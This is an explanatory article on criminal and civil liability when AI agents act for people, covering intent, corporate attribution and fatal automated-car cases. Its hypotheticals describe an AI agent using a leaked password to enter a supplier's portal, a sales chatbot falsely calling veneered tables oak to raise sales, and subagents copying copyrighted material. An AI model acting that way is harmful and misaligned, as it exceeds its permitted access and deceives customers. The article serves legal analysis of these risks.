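# Criminal and civil accountability when an AI agent acts on someone's behalf

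## What is the difference between criminal and civil accountability?

An AI agent is software that takes a goal from a person, then chooses and carries out the steps towards it, such as browsing, buying or running code. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of an AI agent asked to arrange a holiday within a budget. The agent picks the place, finds a room, books the flights and saves the boarding passes. If it breaks the law along the way, for example by paying with a stranger's card, nobody can prosecute or sue it. A court can act only against a person or organisation connected with the agent.

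Criminal law punishes wrongs against society as a whole, and civil law settles what one party owes another. Both can apply to the same event, and a defendant can win one case and lose the other.

### Two kinds of case, and one in between

In the US federal courts, only the government can start a criminal case. According to the U.S. Courts' public guide *Criminal Cases*, the prosecutor presents the evidence to a grand jury, which decides whether it is strong enough to put the defendant on trial. The victim can report the crime and testify but does not run the case. In England the state also brings most prosecutions, but a private person or company can bring one too.

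In a civil case, whoever suffered the harm (the plaintiff, or in England the claimant) files a complaint that sets out the injury and how the defendant caused it, and asks the court for a remedy.

The side that starts a case normally has to prove it, but a criminal case requires much stronger proof than a civil one. A criminal court may convict only on proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains that a civil plaintiff needs a "preponderance of the evidence", which means that the claim is more likely true than not. English lawyers call this the balance of probabilities. The Open University's *Different levels of proof* attributes the higher criminal standard to the imbalance between the state, which has huge resources, and the defendant, who is usually an individual and may lose his liberty.

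The civil standard of proof is a probability above 50%. If a jury thinks a man is 70% likely to have broken into a computer, it must find against him in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one. After a federal acquittal, the government may not appeal or charge him again in federal court for the same offence, but the victim can still pursue a civil claim.

The consequences of losing also differ. A federal criminal sentence may include prison, a fine payable to the government and restitution to the victims. It also leaves a criminal record and brings public blame. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on crime and generative AI, describes criminal law as dealing with conduct that society finds morally blameworthy. A defendant who loses a civil case pays damages, the sum that would "make the plaintiff whole", or obeys a court order to stop doing something. An employer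 or insurer can often pay those damages for the defendant, but nobody can serve a prison sentence for someone else, and a company cannot be imprisoned.

Few criminal or civil cases reach a verdict. More than 90 percent of federal criminal defendants plead guilty, many in return for fewer charges or a lighter sentence, and civil judges encourage the parties to settle.

Regulatory penalties have features of both criminal and civil accountability. A government agency brings the case and the money usually goes to the state, so a penalty resembles a punishment, but the procedure is mostly civil. The LSU Law Center's *The Measure of Damages* counts these cases among the exceptions to the general purpose of civil litigation, which is to compensate people or prevent future harm. In *City of New York v. Benenson* (1963), excerpted in Alexi's *What is the test for a plaintiff to recover damages*, the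 court held the city only to the civil standard of proof even though it was suing for a penalty. Such penalties carry no prison term and often require no proof of a guilty mind. Germany and Italy base their whole system of company liability on administrative law of this kind. Some rules about AI already work this way. The Utah Legislature (2025) gave the state's Division of Consumer Protection the power to enforce its rules on telling consumers that they are dealing with generative AI.

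One act can lead to several kinds of liability at once. The Law Commission gives the example of a lawyer who lets an AI system draft a court filing and submits precedents the system made up. That lawyer has almost certainly broken professional rules, may owe the client damages for negligence, and risks being found in contempt of court. Similarly, both prosecutors and private plaintiffs can enforce the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US federal anti-hacking law.

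### What the defendant had in mind

Most crimes require both a forbidden act, omission or result (the actus reus) and an accompanying guilty state of mind (the mens rea). For example, a witness who tells a court something untrue commits perjury only if she knew it was false or believed it was not true.

The best-known ranking of guilty states of mind comes from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, wrote as a template for state legislatures. The Code is not itself law, but New Jersey copied this part of it closely, as Justia's *General requirements of culpability* (2022) shows. According to the Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the Code aimed to replace words with no fixed meaning, such as "maliciously", with four defined terms that run from most to least blameworthy. The definitions below follow the UMKC School of Law's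 *Model Penal Code*, with strict liability added as a fifth level. Suppose a man reverses out of his drive and crushes a neighbour's bicycle.

- Purpose: the result is his conscious object. He is angry with the neighbour and aims for the bicycle.
- Knowledge: he is aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not he wants it. He sees the bicycle behind his wheel, but he is late for work and reverses anyway.
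- Recklessness: he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. He knows that the neighbour's children leave their bicycles there most evenings, and he backs out in the dark without looking.
- Negligence: he should be aware of such a risk and is not. Snow covers his rear window, and it never occurs to him that anything might be behind the car.
- Strict liability: his state of mind makes no difference. On the way to work he passes a speed camera at 36 in a 30 zone because his speedometer reads low, and he is guilty of speeding although he honestly believed he was under the limit.

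LawShelf, a provider of online law courses, uses an example to distinguish the two highest levels of criminal intent, purpose and knowledge. Wilma plants a bomb on a plane to kill two passengers, and it kills all one hundred people on board. She killed the two purposely and the other ninety-eight knowingly. The ninety-eight deaths were not accidental, even though she did not want to kill those people.

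The distinction between recklessness and negligence matters most for anyone who delegates a task, because it depends on whether the person was aware of the risk. Under the Code, ignoring the risk or failing to notice it must be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. If a criminal statute doesn't specify a state of mind, the Code defaults to recklessness, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. The Code limits strict liability to minor violations and statutes whose drafters plainly intended it.

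Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one believes is probably true, and courts often treat it as knowledge. The man with the car is wilfully blind if he suspects that the bicycle is there and switches off his reversing camera so that he will not see it. The Code reaches a similar result by counting awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge, unless the person actually believes that it does not.

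Not knowing the law is a much weaker excuse than not knowing the facts. Most ordinary federal crimes require the defendant to act "knowingly". According to Just Security, this means the defendant must know the facts that make the conduct criminal, but need not know that it is illegal. Some regulatory offences, such as breaches of export controls, can require the defendant to act "willfully", knowing that the act is unlawful.

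Civil claims usually require much less fault than crimes do. The most common is negligence, where the plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the harm as a result. The failure need not be gross. A few civil claims do depend on knowledge, such as the English claim against someone who receives trust property knowing that it came from a breach of trust. Some civil liability requires no fault at all. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. A person who was merely careless has therefore usually committed no crime, but may still owe a great deal of money.

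### Companies are legal persons, and AI agents are not

Only a legal person can be a defendant. Legal personality is a bundle of rights and duties that usually includes the ability to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. Humans and companies have it, and legal systems can extend it to almost anything, such as the temples in India and the river in New Zealand that the Law Commission mentions.

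A company can therefore owe damages, pay fines and, in the United States and England, be convicted of a crime. But a company has no mind of its own, so to convict it of a crime that requires a guilty mind, an English court generally has to find a human being whose acts and state of mind count as the company's, unless a statute provides another route.

An AI agent has no legal personality in either country. It has no money to pay damages and cannot be imprisoned. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement by a group of specialist lawyers, rests on the premise that AI has no legal personality. According to Freshfields' summary, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), AI systems cannot be liable, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use them. What the AI agent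 "knew" also has no legal weight of its own. The Law Commission notes that for a crime requiring knowledge, the question is what the relevant person knew.

Some American states explicitly ban legal personhood for AI. The Utah Legislature (2024) forbade government bodies to grant or recognise it for AI, along with land, bodies of water and atmospheric gases. Idaho, North Dakota and Tennessee also have bans, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). One motive is to keep blame on humans. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that the sponsor of a similar bill in Oklahoma, which passed the state's House by 94 to 2 in March 2026, wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI".

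The article in AI Frontiers opposes bans on AI personhood because personhood might one day help courts hold very capable AI agents to account, though it expresses doubt that today's language models should have it. The article also concedes that the bans have little immediate effect, since AI systems have no rights or duties to lose. The bans mainly stop judges from giving AI systems rights or duties later.

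The word "agent" can mislead here because it has long had a different meaning in law. A legal agent is a person who has agreed to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control, such as an employee who buys stock for a shop. Software cannot agree to anything as a person, but there is separate case law on whether courts should still treat its acts as those of the person it works for.

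### Who might have to answer

Four parties matter when an AI agent does something unlawful. The user gives the agent its task. The deployer is the business that uses the agent in its own operations or offers it to customers. The developer builds the model or the agent product. The victim suffers the harm and is the one who can sue.

According to the Law Commission, one firm may collect an AI system's training data, another train the model, a third adapt it to a particular job and a fourth write the software around it, and any of them might owe the victim a duty of care. A company that trains a model and runs its own chatbot on it is both developer and deployer. A bank that uses another company's model in its customer-service chat is only a deployer.

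The AI agent can lengthen the chain by itself. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on a person who sets a single task, which the AI agent then splits among thousands of subagents. No human can then easily reconstruct who or what decided each step. This makes it harder for a victim to show what caused the harm, and harder still for a prosecutor, who must also show what a particular person knew.

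### A shop, a supplier and a leaked password

Suppose a shop owner rents an AI agent from a software company to do her purchasing. She wants to know what one of her suppliers charges its trade customers, but the supplier keeps those prices in a password-protected portal. She tells the AI agent to get them, "whatever it takes". The AI agent finds a leaked password online, uses it to log in, copies the prices and sends them to her. The supplier later discovers the login.

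The owner is the user, the shop is the deployer, the software company is the developer and the supplier is the victim. The owner and the shop are separate legal persons if she runs it as a company, but the same legal person if she trades in her own name.

The AI agent does exactly the same thing in each of four versions of the story:

- She ordered the login. She knew about the leaked password and told the AI agent to use it.
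- She saw it happen. She gave only the general instruction, but while the AI agent was working she read in its activity log that it had entered the portal with a leaked password, and she let it continue.
- She had a warning. She never looked at the log, but a fellow shopkeeper who used the same product had told her that it sometimes logged in to places with passwords it had found.
- She had no warning. She never looked at the log, and nothing she had heard or read suggested that the AI agent would do such a thing.

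The supplier suffers the same intrusion in each case. Which of these people and companies can a court convict, and which can the supplier only sue?

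## Who was charged and who settled when automated cars killed people?

Cars were driving themselves on public roads years before AI agents could shop or write code on someone's behalf, and some of those cars have killed people. The resulting cases come closest to testing who is held responsible for an automated system, because investigators could reconstruct what both the car and the person in the driver's seat were doing. Prosecutors brought felony charges against the driver in two of the three American cases below. They did not charge the company that built the automation in any of the three, but those companies faced civil claims.

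### The Uber test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, far from the nearest crosswalk. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own driving system. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel and alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

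The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency. Its investigators used the car's own data to work out the last few seconds:

- 5.6 seconds before impact, the radar picked up Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle.
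- Over the next four seconds the classification switched back and forth between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. At each switch the software discarded its record of her movements, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's lane.
- With 1.2 seconds left, the software placed her directly in the car's path. It then held off braking for one second, a delay that Uber had built in because it worried about false alarms.
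- With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded its first alert and planned a gentle slowdown.
- Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber had programmed the system to brake hard only if that would avoid a crash, so it did not brake hard to reduce the impact. The software also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated twenty variations of the crash with its own system switched on. The car missed the pedestrian in seventeen and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

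The evidence against Vasquez was also strong. Her phone account streamed a television show for the entire drive. Video from inside the car shows her looking down for 34 percent of the time it was moving, including about five of the last six seconds. When police drove the same car along the road at night, the officer driving could see a person standing near Herzberg's starting point from 637 feet away. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), the police calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped more than 42 feet short of her.

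Vasquez's lawyers disputed part of this. They said she was looking at a work messaging program on her work phone while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). She had earlier told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet. According to the tablet's log, she had not touched it for about 19 minutes.

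The NTSB also found many failings at Uber. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record what the system did. Uber then cut this to one, which let it run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's. In the eleven months to February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. Five days before the crash, according to Wired, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division emailed executives and company lawyers, urging them to bring back the second person and run far fewer cars.

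The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight as contributing factors. These safety findings do not determine legal liability, and federal law keeps the agency's reports out of civil damages suits.

### What happened to Uber and to Vasquez

Uber settled first. *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (Vanian, 2018) reported an agreement with Herzberg's family on undisclosed terms eleven days after the crash, and noted that it spared Uber a court ruling on who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone. Herzberg's daughter told Wired that the sum was in the low millions. Uber later settled with Herzberg's parents and son too. These settlements could not end the criminal investigation.

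The Maricopa County Attorney's Office would normally have decided on charges, but it had worked with Uber before, so it passed the file to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of neighbouring Yavapai County. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons. She may have thought that nobody at Uber had committed a crime, that somebody had but the law could not attribute that person's guilt to the company, or that the evidence was too weak. Her letter did not discuss whether any manager should face charges. It recommended further work on Vasquez, including an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

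Polk returned the file to Maricopa County, where a grand jury indicted Vasquez in 2020 for negligent homicide. Arizona defines criminal negligence much as the Model Penal Code does. According to newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber’s self-driving car* (2023), she faced up to eight years in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty instead to endangerment, which means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. Recklessness is a more blameworthy state of mind than negligence, but endangerment does not require that anyone died, and it carries a lighter sentence.

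Vasquez received three years of supervised probation, with a chance to have the felony reduced to a misdemeanour at the end. At the hearing, the prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame because putting her in the car alone made a crash inevitable. Uber had agreed to pay for a criminal defence lawyer when she asked for one in 2018.

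### Two crashes on Tesla's Autopilot

Vasquez was an employee in an experimental car. The drivers in the other two cases were ordinary motorists using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise it at all times.

In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Los Angeles prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Newsday reported that this was believed to be the first felony case against someone using a partly automated driving system. At a preliminary hearing a Tesla engineer testified that sensors showed a hand on the steering wheel, but the car's data showed that nobody had touched the brakes in the six minutes before the crash. Riad pleaded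 no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. He faced more than seven years in prison, but in 2023 the judge gave him two years of probation. The victims' families sued both Riad and Tesla, though no prosecutor charged the company.

The Florida case went to a civil jury, and Tesla did much worse. In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at more than 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians.

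McGee settled with the victims' side before trial, which left Tesla as the only defendant. The jury still had to divide the fault between them, and in August 2025 it assigned 33% to Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That made Tesla responsible for about $43 million of the $129 million awarded as compensation. Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only for its own share, so Tesla does not owe McGee's two-thirds.

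The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Punitive damages punish a defendant and deter others, and in Florida they require clear and convincing evidence of gross negligence or intentional misconduct. That standard of proof is higher than the ordinary civil one but lower than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The award is therefore close to a criminal punishment, although it came in a civil case and gave Tesla no criminal record.

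The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features:

- software that stops drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads
- a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), four business groups supporting Tesla reply that none of these features was standard in 2019, and that Florida law judges a product by what was known when it was made. They also argue that McGee had his foot on the accelerator and so overrode the safety features the car did have. The accelerator argument is a good answer on braking but a weaker one on the other two features, because a car that did not allow Autopilot on that road, or that detected him looking for his phone, might have kept him from taking his eyes off the road.

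Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict or at least to cut the punitive award to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would be a little under $130 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

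### Were the drivers "moral crumple zones"?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that when an automated system fails, blame may land on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over it. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the plant's operators, and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, where much of it fell on the pilots.

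In the Tempe case, Uber had removed the second operator, disabled the Volvo's emergency braking and built in a one-second delay during which nothing warned Vasquez, the remaining operator. She had to stay alert with almost nothing to do. In 39 minutes on public roads that night, the car had prompted her to take over once.

People are bad at supervising automation because they come to trust the machine and stop paying attention. Researchers call this automation complacency, and the NTSB described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of it. Google had already seen the problem in 2013, when it let employees test its self-driving cars on their commutes, found them typing, sleeping and curling their eyelashes, and ended the trial within weeks. A critic of the investigations argues on the human-factors site Visual Expert that the police ignored how much worse people perform as supervisors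 than as drivers, and that the NTSB's verdict on Vasquez contradicts its own analysis.

Elish's idea is hard to apply to Vasquez because she could have prevented the death. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car gave her no misleading information, and she only had to look through the windscreen. A former colleague, whom Uber had fired for taking a photo on duty, told Wired that her conduct was far worse than his. People would not call the driver of an ordinary car a "crumple zone" if they killed a pedestrian while streaming a show.

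One could reply that a person in an ordinary car would hardly ever look down for five seconds at a time, because the car would leave its lane. The automation made the inattention easier and, on most nights, harmless. That seems a fair reason for a lighter sentence, and both Vasquez and Riad avoided prison. But it is a weak reason for no conviction, because Vasquez knew that her whole job was to compensate for a system that might fail.

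Elish's idea better explains why prosecutors charged nobody else. Vasquez's guilt would not have prevented a case against Uber or one of its managers, because criminal law does not divide a fixed amount of blame among defendants. But the case against Vasquez was much easier to prove. A camera had recorded exactly where Vasquez was looking, while Uber's failures consisted of many decisions about staffing and other matters, made by many people over several months.

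The Florida verdict shows that the pattern can change when a company faces a jury. A criminal court can only convict or acquit a defendant, whereas a civil jury can divide fault between the parties by percentage. The jurors put most of the blame on McGee, as Elish would predict, but Tesla faces $243 million in damages.

### A British law that protects the person in the seat

Great Britain has tried to settle in advance who is responsible for how a self-driving car drives. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a human monitoring it. The government must set the safety standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised car needs an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, with the money and competence to answer for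 the car's driving.

While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence if the car speeds, runs a red light or kills someone. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive, have insurance, and take over within a set time when the car issues a warning called a "transition demand". Once that time is up, the ordinary driving offences apply again.

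If the car drives badly, the regulator can fine the company, order it to make changes or withdraw the car's authorisation, but the company does not replace the driver as a criminal defendant. The main criminal offences for companies are giving the regulator false safety information and withholding safety information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. A company whose car kills someone therefore mostly faces regulatory penalties, even though the system is designed to move responsibility from individuals to companies.

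None of the three American drivers would have qualified for the immunity, because it covers only cars that need no supervision, and both Uber's prototype and Tesla's Autopilot depended on a human to watch the road. In Britain, a safety driver who behaved as Vasquez did could still face prosecution for causing death by careless or dangerous driving. The Act's main contribution is to rule out any status in between, so a person is fully the driver unless the car is good enough that they may stop watching. The government aims to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

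### Which lessons apply to AI agents

The main difference between Vasquez and someone using an AI agent is the duty to watch. Uber paid Vasquez to watch the road, and Arizona law requires every driver to take care not to hit pedestrians. Someone who asks an AI agent to find a supplier's prices has no comparable general duty, and uses the agent to avoid doing or supervising the work. If the shop owner in the earlier example never opens the activity log, she has not neglected a job as Vasquez did.

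The type of harm matters just as much. Killing someone is one of the few things that criminal law punishes even when the defendant was only grossly careless, so a driver who kills someone could be convicted for not watching the road. Most of the unlawful things an AI agent can do on a computer are crimes only if someone acted knowingly or intentionally. The CFAA, for instance, requires *intentional* access without authorisation. Under a statute of that kind, a user's failure to watch the agent is not enough by itself for a conviction.

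For these reasons, the crumple zone may work in reverse for software, protecting people from blame. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Because the user's instruction was lawful and general, it is hard to show that the user chose the copying or knew about it, and the developer can say that it only supplied a general-purpose tool. In their view, the AI's autonomy then shields the humans from liability, whereas the car's autonomy did not protect Vasquez in Tempe.

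The road cases apply much more directly where a business assigns someone to watch. Suppose a bank has an AI agent propose payments and pays a clerk to approve each one. After several hundred correct proposals, the clerk will probably approve the next one without reading it, for the same reason that Uber's operators looked at their phones. If that payment is fraudulent, the log will contain the clerk's name and the time of the click. The manager's decision to give one clerk several hundred approvals a day will be much harder to find in the records, and the bank may well prefer to compensate the victim quickly and quietly. Consumer products that ask the user to approve each step have a weaker version of this problem, because a click on "allow" can later be evidence that the user knew what the AI agent was about to do.

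## How can a company or its managers be guilty of a crime?

Sheila Polk did not charge Uber over the crash in Tempe, possibly because the law gave her no way to attribute an individual's guilt to the company. Any legal system that convicts companies needs a rule about whose acts and thoughts count as the company's. Judges and legislators wrote those rules for human employees, and the rules fit badly when an AI agent does the work.

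Suppose a large furniture retailer uses an AI agent to chat with customers on its website. The agent starts telling them that the veneered tables are solid oak, and table sales rise. Here are three ways this could have come about:

- A junior sales assistant, who maintains the agent's instructions, told it to say "oak" because his bonus depends on sales.
- The sales director, who runs the retailer's whole online business, told it to say "oak".
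- Nobody told it to, and nobody noticed. The agent's goal was to sell more tables, and it found that the word "oak" helped.

The assistant and the director would each be guilty of fraud in both the United States and England. Whether the retailer is guilty too depends on the country and on who gave the instruction.

### The US rule: any employee can make the company guilty

Under US federal law, an employer's vicarious liability, which American lawyers call respondeat superior, covers crimes as well as civil claims. A company is guilty if an employee or legal agent commits a crime while doing their job and at least partly to benefit the company.

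The rule goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1909 decision in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States*. Federal law required railways to charge every customer the published rate. For most of 1904, the rate for sugar sent from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds. Two traffic managers agreed by letter to refund 5 cents of that rate to keep a Detroit sugar dealer from switching to shipping by water. A jury convicted the railway and its assistant traffic manager. He had to pay $6,000 and the company $108,000.

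The railway argued that the fine punished innocent shareholders, and that neither they nor the board had authorised a crime or could have done so. The court replied that civil law already made companies pay for their employees' wrongs, even those committed against express orders, and that criminal liability went "only a step farther". It added that the ban on refunds could not be enforced while only individuals could be punished, because the companies kept the extra business. The statute in that case expressly treated an employee's act as the railway's, but federal courts have since applied the rule to federal crimes in general.

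The conditions are easy to meet. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a Hilton purchasing agent in Portland, Oregon, had threatened to stop buying from a supplier unless it paid into a fund to promote the city. Company policy and his superiors' instructions forbade this, but a federal appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction. A good compliance programme is therefore no defence, although prosecutors consider it when deciding whether to charge. The benefit condition protects a company mainly when the employee was working against it, for example by falsifying its records for an outsider who was paying him.

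Hasnas (2010), in *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz*, called the 1909 decision a serious mistake because convicting one party for another's crime conflicts with the ethics behind Anglo-American criminal law. That objection is strongest when the company tried to prevent the offence, as Hilton did, and weaker when the company created the temptation, as the furniture retailer did by tying the assistant's bonus to sales.

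Under the US rule, the retailer is guilty if either the assistant or the director told the agent to lie. If nobody did, the rule gives no basis for finding the retailer guilty. A court might well treat the chat messages as the retailer's own statements, but fraud also requires an intent to deceive. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to charge the railway with the "knowledge and purposes" of its agents, but those agents were people with knowledge and purposes of their own. Some scholars propose treating an algorithm as if it were an employee, but current law does not.

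### Can a company know what no single employee knows?

The disputed "collective knowledge" doctrine might help prosecutors. Under this doctrine, a company knows everything its employees know between them, even if no single employee knows enough to be guilty.

The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit. Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than that by handing over several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and another employee knew another part, the bank knew both. The jury convicted the bank but acquitted the two head tellers tried with it. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning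 that a large company should not escape liability because its knowledge is split among many people.

Other courts have resisted the idea of collective knowledge. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected it in a civil case against the contractor SAIC, which the government accused of making false claims for payment. The court objected that a plaintiff could prove a guilty state of mind by combining pieces of information that each employee held innocently. The Bank of New England decision also relied on more than employees' combined knowledge. The offence had to be wilful, and on that point the court relied partly on the bank's flagrant indifference to its reporting duties.

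Suppose the retailer's catalogue team knows the tables are veneered, while its complaints team knows the chat agent calls them oak. On the collective view, the retailer knows that its agent is giving customers false information. This may be enough for an offence that requires only knowledge. It is probably not enough for fraud, because courts are much less willing to combine employees' intentions than their knowledge.

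Information that exists only in the agent's log is even harder to use, because the First Circuit added together what employees knew and did not consider what the bank's computers had stored. But a company that receives complaints about its agent and refuses to open the log looks a lot like a bank indifferent to its duties.

### The English rule: the directing mind

Under the identification doctrine in English common law, a person's guilty mind counts as the company's only if that person is part of the company's "directing mind and will". This usually means the board and anyone to whom the board has given full control of part of the business.

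In the leading case, *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the reduced packets, put ordinary ones on the shelf and charged a customer the full price. The shop manager had failed to check. Misleading customers about a price was an offence even without a guilty mind, but a company had a defence if it had taken all reasonable precautions and the fault was that of "another person". The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the manager of one shop among several hundred was not Tesco's directing mind, so he counted as "another person" and Tesco was not guilty.

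The doctrine is easy to apply to small firms. If the shop owner who wanted her supplier's prices runs her business as a company, she is plainly its directing mind, and any crime she commits in running it is also the company's. Large firms are much harder to convict. In 2018 the courts threw out charges against Barclays over emergency funds it raised in 2008. The Serious Fraud Office alleged that the bank's chief executive and finance director had acted dishonestly, but the board had not given them full authority over the deal, so their states of mind did not count as the bank's. Courts later cleared every executive who stood trial.

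Judges sometimes conclude that Parliament meant a statute to treat an ordinary employee's knowledge as the company's. In *Tesco Stores v Brent* (1993), a cashier sold an 18-rated video to a boy of 14. The law allowed a seller to escape conviction if it had no reasonable grounds to think the buyer was under age. Tesco said that its directors had never seen the boy. The court held that the cashier's view of him counted, since otherwise no large shop could ever commit the offence.

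This approach works less well when an AI agent replaces the employee. If an automated checkout had sold the video, no cashier would have looked at the boy, and Tesco could argue that nobody in the company had grounds to suspect anything. A court could answer that a shop with no means of judging a customer's age has grounds for suspicion, but that would go further than the Brent decision did.

At common law, the furniture retailer is therefore not guilty of the sales assistant's fraud. It is guilty of the director's fraud only if the board had given the director full control of online sales.

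### Senior managers since 2023

Parliament has since widened the group of people whose crimes can make a company guilty. The *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* made a company guilty of certain economic crimes, including fraud, if a senior manager committed them. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, this took effect on 26 December 2023. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, replaced that provision with one that covers every criminal offence. The common-law doctrine still exists alongside it.

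Section 250 requires that the offender was a senior manager acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to manage them. The company need not have authorised the crime itself. Under the explanatory notes, as the law firm Anthony Collins quotes them, the act need only be of a type that the manager was authorised to carry out. For example, a finance director's job includes making statements about the company's finances, so lying about them falls within the scope of her authority.

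Whether someone is a senior manager depends on their real influence on decisions, not their title, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). Regional managers may therefore qualify. Courts have not yet settled how large a "substantial part" of a business must be, but the manager of a single Tesco shop would probably not qualify.

The test in section 250 is stricter than the US rule in one respect, because it doesn't require the manager to have meant to benefit the company, even in part. Osborne Clarke points out that a company can therefore be guilty of a crime in which its own senior manager cheated it. Hargreaves (2026) notes in *Section 250* that good procedures are not a defence. Prosecutors are unlikely to see much public interest in charging a company that was the victim, but the law leaves the decision to them.

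The furniture retailer is now guilty if the sales director told the agent to lie, because the director runs the whole online business. It is still not guilty of the junior assistant's fraud.

An AI agent cannot be a senior manager, because the Act defines a senior manager as "an individual", which in English statutes means a human being. If a retailer gave an AI agent control of its pricing, stock and advertising, nothing the agent did would count as a senior manager's offence. The company's exposure would depend on the people who set up and supervised the agent.

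### Failure to prevent fraud

Since 1 September 2025, under section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, a large organisation itself commits an offence if an "associated person", even a junior employee, commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients, and the organisation lacked reasonable procedures to prevent this. Nobody in senior management needs to have known. An organisation is large if it meets at least two of these conditions: turnover above £36 million, total assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees.

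The organisation has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that its procedures were reasonable. The Home Office's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), the official guidance on the offence, warns that courts will rarely consider it reasonable for an organisation not to have assessed its fraud risks. The penalty in England is an unlimited fine. Prosecutors may also offer a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they drop the charges if the company pays, reforms and cooperates.

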